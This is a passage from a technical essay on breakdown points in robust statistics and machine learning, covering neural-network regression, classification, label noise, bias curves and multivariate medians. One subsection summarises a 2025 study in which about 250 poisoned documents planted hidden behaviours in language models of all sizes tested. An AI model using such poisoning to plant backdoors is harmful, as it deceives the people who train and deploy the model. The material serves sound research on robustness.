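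Their training method minimises half the trimmed loss plus λ·C(f), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that its functional breakdown point is at least (n − h + 1)/n:

1. Choose any reference function f₀ that the network can represent.
2. If at most n − h observations are false, at least h genuine ones remain. The trimmed loss of f₀ is then at most its average squared error over the genuine data, counting each missing observation as zero.
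3. The full objective at f₀ is therefore at most some finite number M₀, which does not depend on the false values.
4. The fitted function has an objective no higher than this, and the trimmed loss is never negative, so C(f) is at most M₀/λ.

For the ten readings, let f₀ be the flat line at 10.0. Its squared residuals add up to 2.02 and its variation is zero, so M₀ = 2.02/20 = 0.101. With h = 9 and λ = 0.001, no single false reading can raise the variation above 101.

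The proof uses only the fact that C is never negative, so it works for any penalty, including the penalty on the weights. The guarantee is therefore only as informative as the penalty, and variation misses two kinds of failure. The first is a flat function at the wrong height, since a flat function has zero variation at any height. With h = 5, an opponent can set five of the ten readings to one billion. The flat line at one billion then has zero trimmed loss and zero variation, so it minimizes the objective, even though the functional breakdown point is still at least 6/10. Keeping h well above half of n, as Okuno and Yagishita do, avoids this.

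In d dimensions, a spike of height H and width w adds roughly H^q·w^(d − kq) to the variation. With two inputs and q = 2, narrowing the spike leaves this amount unchanged when k = 1 and raises it steeply when k = 2. With five inputs, narrowing the spike reduces it even when k = 2, so a sufficiently flexible network could reach a distant outlier while adding little variation. Preventing this would require higher-order derivatives (larger k).

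Sorting the residuals is awkward for gradient descent, so the method gives each observation an extra variable that can absorb its residual. Minimising over these variables recovers the trimmed loss. The algorithm estimates the integral from derivatives at random points, redrawn at each step. Okuno and Yagishita prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but the breakdown theorem is about the global minimum.

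Their main experiment used four wavy functions of two inputs, each sampled with a little noise on a grid of 100 points. They moved three of the responses to about 5, far outside the functions' range. The networks had three hidden layers of 100 units, and the new method trimmed 10% of the data. The table gives the mean squared prediction error on new points, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Checkered | Volcano | Stripe | Plane |
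|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, Huber's loss | 0.124 | 0.130 | 0.498 | 0.001 |
| Network, Huber's loss | 0.634 | 1.031 | 0.488 | 0.043 |
| Network, Tukey's loss | 0.458 | 0.413 | 0.304 | 0.017 |
| Network that repeatedly drops high-loss points | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.527 | 0.011 |
| Network, trimmed loss and variation, k = 1 | 0.088 | 0.082 | 0.223 | 0.010 |
| Network, trimmed loss and variation, k = 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.119 | 0.007 |

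On the checkered and volcano functions, a flat plane predicted better than a network trained with Huber's or Tukey's loss. Those networks' results also varied widely. On the checkered function, the Huber network's error had a standard deviation of 0.608 across the five runs, almost as large as its average.

In a separate test on the checkered function, the method's trimmed loss and variation penalty together gave an error of 0.064. The trimmed loss alone gave 0.187, with accurate predictions away from the outliers but sharp peaks near them. The variation penalty alone gave 0.356, because the outliers distorted the whole surface.

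With 5% of the training responses shifted by two standard deviations, the new method had clearly lower errors than the other networks on two of three public data sets. For car fuel consumption, its errors were 0.21 to 0.23, against 0.75 to 1.13 for the others. On liver data, the network that drops high-loss points had an error of 1.15, against 1.55 for the new method. The shifts were modest, so these tests are more informative about ordinary errors than about worst cases.

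### What happens during training

Werner keeps the definition based on weights but applies it to the whole course of training. A network breaks down if false data can make its weights arbitrarily large in any epoch (pass through the data). He rules out early stopping because otherwise a network stopped at its starting weights would count as robust.

His first result is that the breakdown point is 1/n for any unbounded loss whose gradient does not vanish for large residuals, even when only responses are corrupted. Such losses include the squared error, Huber's loss and the absolute error. With the squared error, one huge response gives a huge gradient. According to the proof, when the gradient is bounded, the outlier still adds a constant pull in every epoch, so the output weights eventually diverge.

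The second half of that argument leaves out the effect of the genuine observations on the fit. A network without hidden layers is a linear regression, and for ten readings at times 1 to 10, a line fitted by minimizing absolute error withstands two false responses of any size. The conclusion seems right for a network flexible enough to follow the outlier while still fitting everything else.

Werner also shows that averaging only the h smallest gradients raises the breakdown point to (n − h + 1)/n. He warns that this trimming can fail if an opponent can watch training and change the false responses as it proceeds. The opponent can keep half of the responses slightly above the current predictions, so that the false residuals are the smallest. Trimming then removes the genuine data, and the network's predictions drift upwards for as long as training lasts.

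False inputs are harder to analyse because their effect depends on the weights. A ReLU unit with a negative weight outputs zero for a huge positive input, so the outlier has no effect through that unit until training changes the weight's sign.

His simulations covered 15,552 configurations, with 100 data sets for each combination of settings. The data sets had 150 to 1,000 training observations and 5 to 50 inputs, and the share of contamination was 10%, 25% or 40%. Werner compared the squared error, Huber's loss, Tukey's loss and squared errors with 10%, 25% or 50% of the data trimmed, but not the absolute error. Some of the patterns were:

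- Trimming half of the data held up best under heavy contamination, though it sometimes did worse on clean data.
- Trimming 25% occasionally did much worse than trimming half when 40% of the data were false, and in some settings it did so even when only 25% were false.
- The logistic activation function, whose output stays between 0 and 1, gave good protection against false inputs but none against false responses.
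- Deep networks with the squared error sometimes fitted the contaminated data almost perfectly, and their error on clean test data could then be more than a million times that of the robust networks.

Werner uses the share of training runs that fail to converge as a proxy for breakdown. This proxy is misleading when a network fits the outliers, because the network converges quickly and counts as a success. Test error is the more informative of his measures.

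Many practitioners rescale responses to the range from 0 to 1 before training, and Werner found that this greatly helped convergence. Rescaling also makes infinite responses impossible, so a network may no longer be able to break down in the formal sense. But if the last of the ten readings is 1000, rescaling squeezes the nine genuine readings into the range from 0 to 0.0014, which makes them nearly indistinguishable before training starts.

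### A proof for predictions and scale together

Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, fit the scale of the errors along with the network. Because the network's weights are not unique, they define breakdown by the predictions and the scale instead. The method breaks down if the largest prediction at the observed inputs, or the scale, goes to infinity. They keep the scale above a small positive limit, so it cannot collapse to zero.

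Their loss replaces the logarithm in maximum likelihood with a power β of the assumed density. For normal errors, an observation with scaled residual r then counts with weight

exp(−βr²/2)

With β = 0.3, an observation three standard deviations away has a weight of 0.26, and one ten standard deviations away has a weight below one in a million. As β goes to 0, every weight goes to 1 and the method becomes maximum likelihood.

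They prove that the asymptotic breakdown point is 1/2 for every β above 0 and up to 1, and 0 for maximum likelihood, including with Laplace errors. Their analysis of tiny amounts of contamination shows that, with Laplace errors, one false response has a limited effect on the predictions but an unlimited effect on the scale. Networks can therefore have a robust centre and a fragile scale, as in the example of ten readings.

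Three conditions limit how far the theorem applies in practice. First, only the responses can be false. Second, the false responses must all move off to infinity and stay spread out rather than pile up on a single value. Third, each input must have a whole distribution of responses, most of them genuine, so no function can pass through all of them. With one response per input, a network can pass through an outlier, which then has a residual of zero and gets full weight.

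In experiments, Ghosh and Jana trained networks to fit seven functions, using 1,000 data sets for each function and up to 30% contamination. The table gives the average squared error on clean test data for two of the functions. For the Doppler curve, an oscillating function of one input, only the responses were false. For the sum of bumps, a function of two inputs, the false observations had false inputs too.

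| Loss | Doppler, clean | Doppler, 30% false | Bumps, clean | Bumps, 10% false | Bumps, 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.0126 | 0.4102 | 0.0048 | 0.0562 | 0.2300 |
| Absolute error | 0.0137 | 0.0256 | 0.0052 | 0.0646 | 0.2201 |
| Huber | 0.0131 | 0.0667 | 0.0044 | 0.0482 | 0.2244 |
| Tukey | 0.0132 | 0.0181 | 0.0066 | 0.0046 | 0.0126 |
| New loss, β = 0.1 | 0.0127 | 0.3148 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0913 |
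| New loss, β = 0.3 | 0.0131 | 0.0140 | 0.0045 | 0.0053 | 0.0080 |

The absolute error did well against false responses but no better than the squared error against false inputs, as in linear regression. An asymptotic breakdown point of 1/2 does not guarantee a good fit with fewer outliers. Both β = 0.1 and β = 0.3 have that breakdown point, but with 30% false responses β = 0.1 did almost as badly as the squared error on the Doppler curve.

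The Doppler network had 10,351 weights and only 800 observations. Yet when trained with the absolute error, it mostly did not fit the outliers, unlike the networks of Okuno and Yagishita. The spacing of the data probably explains much of the difference. With 800 points along one input, every outlier has non-outlying points so close to it that the network could fit it only with an extremely narrow spike. Their 10 by 10 grid leaves plenty of room around an outlier, so a network can fit it with a wider bump.

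Least trimmed squares scored the same as ordinary squared error on the Doppler curve to four decimal places. The rule that sets the amount of trimming seems to have set it to zero, so this comparison gives little evidence about trimming.

### Counting the outliers that spoil a guarantee

Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, define breakdown as the failure of an accuracy guarantee, rather than as something becoming infinite, as in the approaches so far. For a target error R and a confidence level such as 95%, the breakdown number is the smallest number of outliers that, added to N genuine observations, can make the prediction error exceed R more often than the confidence level allows.

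This removes the need for equivariance. A rule that always returns the same function has a classical breakdown point of 1, but its breakdown number is 0 because it misses a demanding target even on clean data.

Lecué and Lerasle's estimator relies on the median of means, which divides the data into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the averages. If the last of the ten readings is 1000 and the blocks are pairs in order, the averages are 9.35, 9.75, 10.0, 10.25 and 505.3, with a median of 10.0. One outlier can distort only one block, so the median is safe as long as most blocks contain no outliers. To learn a function, Lecué and Lerasle apply this method to differences in squared error between two candidate functions, and look for the candidate that does best against its strongest rival. In practice, the algorithm repeatedly finds the block with the median difference, takes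 a gradient step on that block, and reshuffles the data.

The breakdown number of this estimator is of the order of N times the best achievable rate of error. For a linear model with d coefficients and noise variance σ², that rate is σ²d/N, so the breakdown number is of the order of σ²d and does not depend on the sample size N. With 20 coefficients and a noise variance of 1, the estimator can tolerate around 20 outliers, up to a constant factor, whether there are a thousand observations or a million. That is 2% of the observations in the first case and 0.002% in the second.

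The tolerated share of outliers falls as the sample grows because the target becomes stricter, even though the estimator is no weaker. Beyond the breakdown number, the squared error grows in proportion to the number of outliers divided by N. Two hundred outliers in a million observations would give a squared error of the order of 0.0002 instead of 0.00002, which misses the target but would be harmless in most uses.

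### When the response is a label

In classification the response is a label, so a false response can only be a wrong label and cannot be arbitrarily large. Logistic regression, the standard method for two labels, models the probability of label 1 as

p(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a + bx)))

and fits a and b by maximum likelihood. Suppose the ten readings, in order, have labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The fitted slope b is about 5, and the model predicts label 1 for readings above 10.0. Now replace the last observation with a reading of 1000 labelled 0. The slope becomes −0.007, and every genuine reading gets a probability of about 0.44. The classifier now predicts label 0 for all of them.

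In this example, the slope shrank to nearly zero instead of going to infinity, because a large positive slope would have made the model almost certain of the wrong answer at 1000. Christophe Croux, Cécile Flandre and Gentiane Haesbroeck proved in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression Model* (2002) that, in general, added outliers cannot send the estimate to infinity, but severe ones can drive it to zero.

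The fitted coefficients of a logistic regression stay bounded when the genuine classes overlap, because every boundary then leaves some genuine observation on the wrong side. The loss of that observation grows without limit as the coefficients grow. Setting all the coefficients to zero gives a loss of only log 2 per observation, so extremely large coefficients cannot minimize the total loss.

If the opponent may replace observations, the slope can explode to infinity, but this may do little harm. Changing the labels of 9.8 and 10.2 makes the two classes perfectly separable at 10.0, so the likelihood keeps rising as the slope goes to infinity. For this data set, the resulting classifier is still useful because its threshold stays near 10.0, whereas a slope of zero would make it useless. The classical definition nevertheless counts the infinite slope as breakdown and not the slope of zero.

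Requiring equivariance does not fix the definition of the breakdown point either. Davies and Gather note that the natural requirements for logistic regression are that swapping the labels reverses the sign of the coefficients and that rescaling the inputs rescales the coefficients to match. An estimator that always sets the coefficients to zero meets both requirements and has a breakdown point of 1, but it gives every input a probability of one half.

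They also give a less trivial example, which minimises the squared error of the probabilities plus a small multiple ε of (a + bx)², averaged over the data. With all coefficients at zero the average squared error is 1/4, so the penalty at the best fit cannot exceed 1/4. That bounds a + bx at every observation, and two genuine readings with different values of x are enough to bound a and b. With k inputs the breakdown point is 1 − k/n, or 9/10 for the ten readings. As with the constant classifier, this guarantees only that the coefficients stay finite.

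### The robust support vector machine

A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves the widest possible margin between them. Its usual penalty for points on the wrong side, the hinge loss, grows without limit, so a single extreme point can dominate the fit. Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, analyse a version that discards the worst-fitting share μ of the training data. A second setting, ν, requires at least a share ν − μ of the data to determine the boundary.

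Let r be the share of the data in the smaller class. Kanamori and colleagues prove that the function that defines the boundary, leaving aside its constant term, has a breakdown point of exactly μ if

μ < r/2 and ν − μ ≤ 2(r − 2μ)

The breakdown point here is the largest tolerable share of false observations, which may have any input and either label. It is lower than μ if either condition fails.

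The second condition comes from counting points. Fitting the machine means finding the shortest distance between two sets, each made of weighted averages of the points in one class. The weight on any one point is capped, so each average must include at least a share (ν − μ)/2 of the data. The opponent can replace a share μ of the data, all in the smaller class, and the trimming may then discard another μ of genuine points from it. That leaves r − 2μ of the data as genuine points in that class. If this is at least (ν − μ)/2, some average uses only genuine points, and the distance stays bounded. Otherwise every average in that class includes a false point, which the opponent can move arbitrarily far away.

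With two equal classes and μ = 0.1, the condition allows ν up to 0.7. If the smaller class has a quarter of the data, the limit on ν falls to 0.2. Since r is at most one half, the method cannot tolerate outliers that make up a quarter or more of the data.

The kernel is the function that measures how similar two inputs are. If it is bounded and the second inequality is strict, the constant term in the boundary has the same breakdown point. For unbounded kernels, such as the linear one, the proof gives the exact value only for some settings.

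Kanamori and colleagues tested the inequality on 200 points arranged in two spirals, replacing some points of one class with random outliers. When the settings violated it, the fitted function became very large and the test error approached 50%, no better than guessing. With a linear kernel, the error was also high for some settings that satisfied the inequality, because a straight line can't separate two spirals even when the fitted function stays finite.

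### Random label flips

Discussions of classifiers with K classes often include another threshold that looks like a breakdown point. In *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Aritra Ghosh, Himanshu Kumar and P. S. Sastry showed that the absolute error tolerates random label flips at any rate below 1 − 1/K. With ten classes, any share of wrong labels below 90% is tolerated.

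The absolute error for an observation with label y is 2(1 − p_y), where p_y is the probability that the network gives to y. Summed over all K possible labels, this is always 2K − 2, whatever the network predicts. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η and each wrong label is equally likely. The expected loss on the noisy labels is then

(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) · (expected loss on the clean labels) + a constant

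The factor in front is positive when η is below 1 − 1/K, so the same network minimises both. With ten classes and η = 0.8, the factor is 0.11, so the ranking of networks stays the same but the differences in their expected loss shrink to a ninth. The argument does not apply to cross-entropy, −log p_y, the usual loss for classifiers, because its sum over the labels is not constant.

Below the threshold, the true label is still the most common one among the images of each class. At η = 0.8, for example, 20% of a class's images keep their label, and each of the nine wrong labels gets about 9%.

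This theorem assumes that labels are flipped at random, independently of the inputs, so it does not give a breakdown point. An opponent would concentrate the flips. With ten classes of equal size, changing just over half of the labels in one class to a single other label corrupts slightly more than 5% of the data, and the absolute error then favours the wrong label for that whole class. The theorem also concerns the expected loss with unlimited data, and it does not apply to a network that memorises its training labels.

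*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu, 2018) reported that networks trained with the absolute error learn slowly and do poorly on harder data sets. Cross-entropy multiplies the gradient of p_y by 1/p_y, which gives extra weight to examples that the network gets wrong, whereas the absolute error does not. Zhang and Sabuncu proposed the loss (1 − p_y^q)/q, which lies between the two. *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Xingjun Ma and colleagues, 2020) showed that a simple normalisation gives any loss the constant-sum property, but that losses with this property tend to underfit.

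### A share or a number

A breakdown point is a share of the data, but for an attacker who adds data to a huge collection, the number of false items may matter more. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the largest on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of all the sizes tested. For the largest model, they made up 0.00016% of the training text.

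This result does not give a breakdown point, because the hidden behaviour is a specific change and not an arbitrarily large error. But the number of bad observations needed stays fixed as the sample grows, as it does for the mean, which one observation can break at any sample size, and for the breakdown number of Lecué and Lerasle. The share needed therefore shrinks towards zero, so the share at one sample size is a poor guide to the share at another.

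Whether the share or the number of false examples is the better measure depends on where they come from. A faulty sensor spoils a roughly constant share of its readings, so the share describes the risk well. Someone who plants documents on the web has to do the work of planting each one, however much other text the model trains on, so the number is more useful.

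## What the breakdown point does not measure

Below the breakdown point, the worst possible error is finite, but it can still be large enough to make an estimate useless.

The Welsch loss levels off for large residuals. With a width of c = 1000, its breakdown point for the ten readings is 5/10, the same as the median's. Yet if 1000 replaces 10.7, the estimate moves from 10.0 to about 53, because a reading 990 away still pulls strongly at this width. Replacing 10.7 with one billion has almost no effect. A single false reading can shift this estimate by up to about 48, which does not count as breakdown but would ruin most uses of the data. Tyler noted in his comment on Davies and Gather's 2005 paper that as the width grows, the estimate becomes more like the sample mean, even though its breakdown point rises towards one half.

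Po-Ling Loh (2023), in the lecture slides *Robust statistics*, calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion" that does not depend on the distribution of the data. The maximum bias curve b(ε) gives the largest possible error for each share ε of outliers, so it contains much more information than the breakdown point, which is only the share at which the curve becomes infinite.

### The median's largest error

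Suppose a share ε of all the data are outliers, and the rest, the genuine data, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Φ(b) be the share of the genuine data below b.

1. The outliers do the most harm when they all lie on the same side, say above the median.
2. Only genuine data then lie below the median b, and they must make up half of the total, so (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2.
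3. Solving for b gives the maximum bias:

b(ε) = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile, the point with a given share of the distribution below it. At ε = 1/2 that share is the whole distribution, so the point is infinitely far away.

The table compares the median with Huber's loss, using the equation that Bosse and colleagues used for their bias curves. All errors are in standard deviations of the genuine data.

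| Share of outliers | Median | Huber, c = 1 | Huber, c = 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.23 | infinite |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.53 | infinite |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.93 | infinite |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.13 | 1.55 | infinite |

The first three estimators all have a breakdown point of one half, but when 40% of the data are outliers, the largest error under Huber's loss with c = 2 is 1.6 times the median's.

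Outliers can do this damage to the median from nearby, as long as they lie above the point where the median ends up. If 40% of the data sit one standard deviation above the true centre, the median is off by 0.97 standard deviations, even though nothing in the data looks extreme.

Near the breakdown point, the median's error grows slowly because the normal distribution has thin tails. It can reach 2.06 with 49% outliers and only 2.88 with 49.9%.

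These figures assume that outliers mix with the genuine data. An opponent can do more harm by replacing the lowest genuine observations with high outliers. The median then moves to the point that had a share 1/2 + ε of the genuine data below it, and the errors for the four shares in the table become 0.25, 0.52, 0.84 and 1.28.

No translation-equivariant estimator has a smaller maximum bias under mixing than the median. Huber proved this in 1964, and Loh's slides outline the argument. One valid contaminated distribution follows the genuine density (1 − ε)φ(x), where φ is the normal density, up to the point b(ε) and continues beyond it as the mirror image of that part, so it is symmetric about b(ε). Its reflection about zero is also a valid contaminated distribution, centred at −b(ε). A translation-equivariant estimator gives answers 2b(ε) apart for the two distributions, but the true centre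 is 0 in both cases, so at least one answer is wrong by b(ε) or more.

### The influence function

The influence function describes the effect of a tiny share of outliers at a given point x. For an estimator T and a distribution F, it is

IF(x) = lim [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t, as t goes to 0

where Δₓ is the distribution that puts all its probability at x. It is the derivative of the estimate as contamination at x begins.

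For the mean, the influence function IF(x) is x minus the mean, which is unbounded. For the median of standard normal data, a small share t of outliers above the centre moves the estimate to the point b where Φ(b) is about 1/2 + t/2. The density at the centre is 0.399, so b is about 1.25t, and the influence function is about 1.25 for every x above the centre and −1.25 for every x below it. For an M-estimator, the influence function is the score ψ(x) divided by the average slope of ψ over the genuine data, so it is bounded whenever the score is.

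The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function. It is also the slope of the maximum bias curve at zero, so multiplying it by the share of outliers ε gives a quick estimate of the largest error. For the median, this estimate is 0.125 with 10% outliers, against a true value of 0.140. With 25% outliers it is 0.31 against 0.43, and with 40% it is 0.50 against 0.97. Hampel's rule of thumb for how far to trust this linear estimate seems slightly generous here.

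The influence function also shows which observations affect the estimate most. Under a redescending loss, it returns to zero for distant outliers, so moderate ones distort the estimate most. The median's influence function jumps at the centre, which makes the median sensitive to small changes in the middle readings. Changing one of the ten readings from 10.1 to 10.2 moves the median by 0.05 but the mean by only 0.01.

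An estimator with a bounded influence function can still be unstable when more than a tiny share of the data are outliers. Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, says this is true of some weighted averages of the ordered observations. He advises checking the breakdown point of any method built from the influence function.

### What protection costs on clean data

The influence function also gives an estimator's precision. In large samples, the variance of the estimate is the average of IF(x)² over the data, divided by n. For standard normal data, that average is 1 for the mean. For the median, IF(x) is about ±1.25, so the average is about 1.57 (exactly π/2). The median is therefore about 64% as efficient as the mean (1/1.57) and needs about 57% more observations to reach the same precision.

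The median loses precision on normal data because it uses only which side of the centre each reading lies on and ignores the distances, which also carry information. Huber's loss uses distances up to the cut-off c, so raising c recovers precision but lets outliers do more damage.

| Estimator | Gross-error sensitivity | Efficiency, normal data |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.25 | 64% |
| Huber, c = 1 | 1.46 | 90% |
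| Huber, c = 1.345 | 1.64 | 95% |
| Huber, c = 2 | 2.10 | 99% |
| Mean | infinite | 100% |

Hampel proved that for any limit on the gross-error sensitivity, the most precise M-estimator for normal data uses Huber's loss with some cut-off.

Among these estimators of a single centre, efficiency conflicts with keeping the error small below breakdown, not with the breakdown point, which is one half in every row except the last. In regression, high-breakdown methods such as least median of squares do lose a lot of efficiency, although MM-estimators recover most of it. *Breakdown versus efficiency* (He, 1994) warned that the conflict between the two "needs to be interpreted with care".

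Efficiency on exactly normal data can also mislead. In 1914 the astronomer Arthur Eddington recommended the mean absolute deviation over the standard deviation as a measure of spread. Ronald Fisher replied in 1920 that the standard deviation is 12% more efficient for normal errors. In 1960 John Tukey found that the mean absolute deviation is more efficient whenever between 0.2% and 50% of the errors are three times as spread out as the rest. Huber, who recounts this history, estimates that gross errors typically make up between 1% and 10% of real data.

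Both measures of spread have an asymptotic breakdown point of 0, so the breakdown point does not measure an advantage that matters for ordinary data. Under Tukey's model, the median estimates a centre about as precisely as the mean when 10% of the errors are three times as spread out as the rest, and more precisely when the share is somewhat larger.

### Many dimensions

An easy way to estimate the centre of data with d columns is to take the median of each column. This coordinate-wise median has a breakdown point of one half for every d, but its error grows with d.

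Suppose the columns of the genuine data are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and 10% of the rows are outliers. If the opponent makes every entry in those rows huge and positive, each column's median moves by 0.14. With d columns, the straight-line distance between the estimate and the true centre is √(d × 0.14²), or 0.14√d, which is 1.4 for 100 columns and 14 for 10,000. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) reports that the error of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, also grows with √d, even with unlimited data.

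The Tukey median avoids this growth. For any candidate point, draw a flat boundary through it, find the share of the data on each side, and turn the boundary to make one side's share as small as possible. This smallest share is the point's depth, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. A short argument limits its error:

1. With a share ε of outliers, the true centre has a depth of at least (1 − ε)/2, because every boundary through it has half of the genuine data on each side.
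2. Take a point at distance b from the true centre and place the boundary at right angles to the line joining them. The far side holds a share (1 − ε)Φ(−b) of genuine data and at most ε of outliers.
3. The deepest point must be at least as deep as the true centre, so (1 − ε)Φ(−b) + ε ≥ (1 − ε)/2.

For ε = 0.1 this gives b ≤ 0.28 in any number of dimensions, while the coordinate-wise median can do worse in five or more. But the limit on the Tukey median becomes infinite at ε = 1/3, its breakdown point in two or more dimensions when the data are symmetric and outliers are only added. *When does the Tukey median work?* (2020) shows that this breakdown point falls to 1/4 if the opponent can also remove genuine data, and to 1/(d + 1) in d dimensions if outliers are only added but the data are not symmetric.

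Someone choosing by breakdown point alone would therefore prefer the coordinate-wise median, the less accurate method for 100 columns and 10% outliers. Bateni, Minasyan and Dalalyan (2022) point out this reversal in *Nearly minimax robust estimator of the mean vector*. Their estimator has a breakdown point of one half and an error within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. The Tukey median is impractical with many columns because, according to Loh, its computing time is of order n^(d−1). Filtering, which repeatedly finds the direction in which the data vary most and removes suspicious points along it, is much faster and has an error of order ε√log(1/ε) for normal data.

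*Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (2026) proves a breakdown point of one half in any dimension for another estimator of the centre. In its simulation, the outliers formed a cluster centred 100 units from the true centre, and the error stayed far below 100 in every dimension tested, for up to 50% outliers. This supports the theorem, but a cluster so far away is easy to tell apart from the genuine data. Outliers only a few units away would be a harder test of accuracy.

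### The threshold breakdown point

In many applications, the useful question is how much bad data it takes to cause an error that matters. Ke and Avella Medina define the threshold breakdown point as the smallest share of observations whose replacement can move the estimate by at least a chosen amount η:

BP(η) = (1/n) · min { m : |T(y) − T(x)| ≥ η for some y that differs from x in at most m places }

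For a convex loss, there is an exact formula. Let x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎ be the ordered observations and θ the original estimate, and suppose the score ψ is symmetric with a largest pull of B. Then n·BP(η) is the smallest m that meets at least one of these conditions:

m·B ≥ −Σ ψ(x₍ᵢ₎ − θ − η), summed over i > m

m·B ≥ Σ ψ(x₍ᵢ₎ − θ + η), summed over i ≤ n − m

The first condition covers upward shifts, and the second covers downward shifts. The first is the same balance of pulls that gave a count of three false readings for a shift of 0.5 under Huber's loss. The results for the ten readings are as follows.

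| Shift in the estimate | Mean | Huber, c = 1 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| 0.3 | 1/10 | 2/10 | 3/10 |
| 0.5 | 1/10 | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| 0.8 | 1/10 | 4/10 | 5/10 |
| arbitrarily large | 1/10 | 5/10 | 5/10 |

Only the last row gives the classical breakdown point. The median and Huber's loss look the same in that row but differ in the middle rows.

Conversely, the m-sensitivity is the largest shift that replacing m observations can cause. As the sample grows, it approaches the maximum bias curve for replacement. Ke and Avella Medina also treat both quantities as estimates with sampling error, and compute confidence intervals for them using a bootstrap, which repeatedly reweights the data at random. In their simulations with 1,000 observations and an estimated scale, estimates from samples with heavier tails tended to be easier to shift.

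The same approach applies to a statistical test, by counting how many observations must change to reverse its decision. Ke and Avella Medina reanalysed a trial of whether calcium lowers blood pressure in 21 African-American men, of whom 10 took calcium and 11 a placebo. They compared the centres of the two groups with three robust losses and found no significant difference in the original data. With Huber's loss, changing one observation could make the one-sided test significant at the 5% level. One change could not make it significant at the 0.1% level, even when it could affect the standard error as well as the centres.

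The estimated difference between the groups breaks down completely only when five observations, half of the smaller group, are false. That figure alone could make the trial's conclusion seem much more secure than it was. The result depends on the worst single change, so a typical recording error might not have reversed the decision.

### How much a high breakdown point matters

Davies and Gather, whose counterexamples exposed weaknesses in the definition, call the breakdown point's role "important though at times controversial". Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, wrote that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point close to 50% is "just as foolish" as uncritically using a method whose breakdown point is below 5%. He thought his 1983 paper with Donoho, combined with Tukey's emphasis on heavy tails, had led some people to exaggerate the importance of high-breakdown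 regression.

Huber (2009) considers the breakdown point most useful in small samples. In a large sample with heavy contamination, there may be enough bad data to study separately, for example by fitting a mixture of two populations. He also argues that high-breakdown regression can be unstable. Suppose an experiment puts half of its observations at each end of a range. No regression-equivariant method can then have a breakdown point above about 1/4, since corrupting half of the observations at one end is enough to move the line there. But if the inputs at each end differ by tiny amounts, the breakdown point of least median of squares rises to nearly 1/2.

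Huber attributes the improvement to extrapolation. When most of the observations at one end are false, the method fits a line through the cluster at the other end. If that cluster spans only 1% of the range, extending the line across the whole range magnifies small errors about a hundredfold, so even rounding errors can matter. The estimate stays bounded but may be far from the truth.

Hampel defended the concept but wanted to adapt it to each problem. In 1975 he had proposed a version for regression that takes the observed inputs as given, which he considered more informative once the data are in. For correlations, he cited a 1978 thesis by Yves-Laurent Grize. In one setting, Grize found breakdown points of 0.29 for Kendall's rank correlation, 0.25 for the quadrant correlation and 0.21 for Spearman's rank correlation, but in other settings Kendall's and Spearman's had a breakdown point of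 1. For data with many columns, Hampel thought it more reasonable to give up exact equivariance than to reach a breakdown point of 50% with what he called "pathological" estimators. Gross errors often affect single columns, so they do not respect the equivariance that the method preserves.

Xuming He took a middle position in the same discussion, urging statisticians to remember "the spirit, not the letter" of the definition. He thought there was usually no good reason to aim for the highest possible breakdown point, but he accepted that the measure is pessimistic, as long as users know what it measures. He saw some truth in the complaint that high-breakdown estimators are locally unstable, about as much as in the claim that efficient estimators usually have low breakdown points. Rousseeuw, who developed many high-breakdown methods, preferred the name "breakdown value", partly because "we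 aim for higher, not lower values". Tyler disagreed for redescending losses, where he thought the breakdown point might describe an estimator more than it measures its quality.

Part of the disagreement depends on where bad data come from. Huber distinguishes malicious contamination, in which an opponent chooses which observations to corrupt, from stochastic contamination, in which observations are corrupted at random. *Sign-constrained robust least squares, subjective breakdown point* traces the idea of stochastic breakdown to Donoho and Huber's 1983 paper.

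In the earlier example of 100 observations in ten equal groups, an opponent can cause breakdown with only five false observations, all in the same group. If five false observations are picked at random, the probability that they all fall in one group is about 1 in 30,000. With 20 picked at random, the probability that some group contains at least five is still only about one in four. The breakdown point of 5% is therefore far too pessimistic for errors that occur at random, but it is more relevant for a fault that affects a whole group, such as a badly calibrated instrument.

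### Outliers that hide one another

The best argument for high-breakdown methods is that analysts seldom know how much of their data is bad. Even if real data contain only 1% to 10% gross errors, finding and removing the outliers before using an efficient method may not be enough, because several outliers can mask one another and keep a low-breakdown method from detecting any of them.

Suppose an analyst tests each of the ten readings against the mean and standard deviation of the other nine, and flags any that lie more than three standard deviations away. If 1000 replaces 10.7, the false reading lies more than 2,000 standard deviations from the mean of the others, so the test flags it. If 1000 replaces both 10.6 and 10.7, each false reading is tested against nine readings that include the other. Those nine have a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 330, so each false reading is only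 2.7 standard deviations away and the test flags neither.

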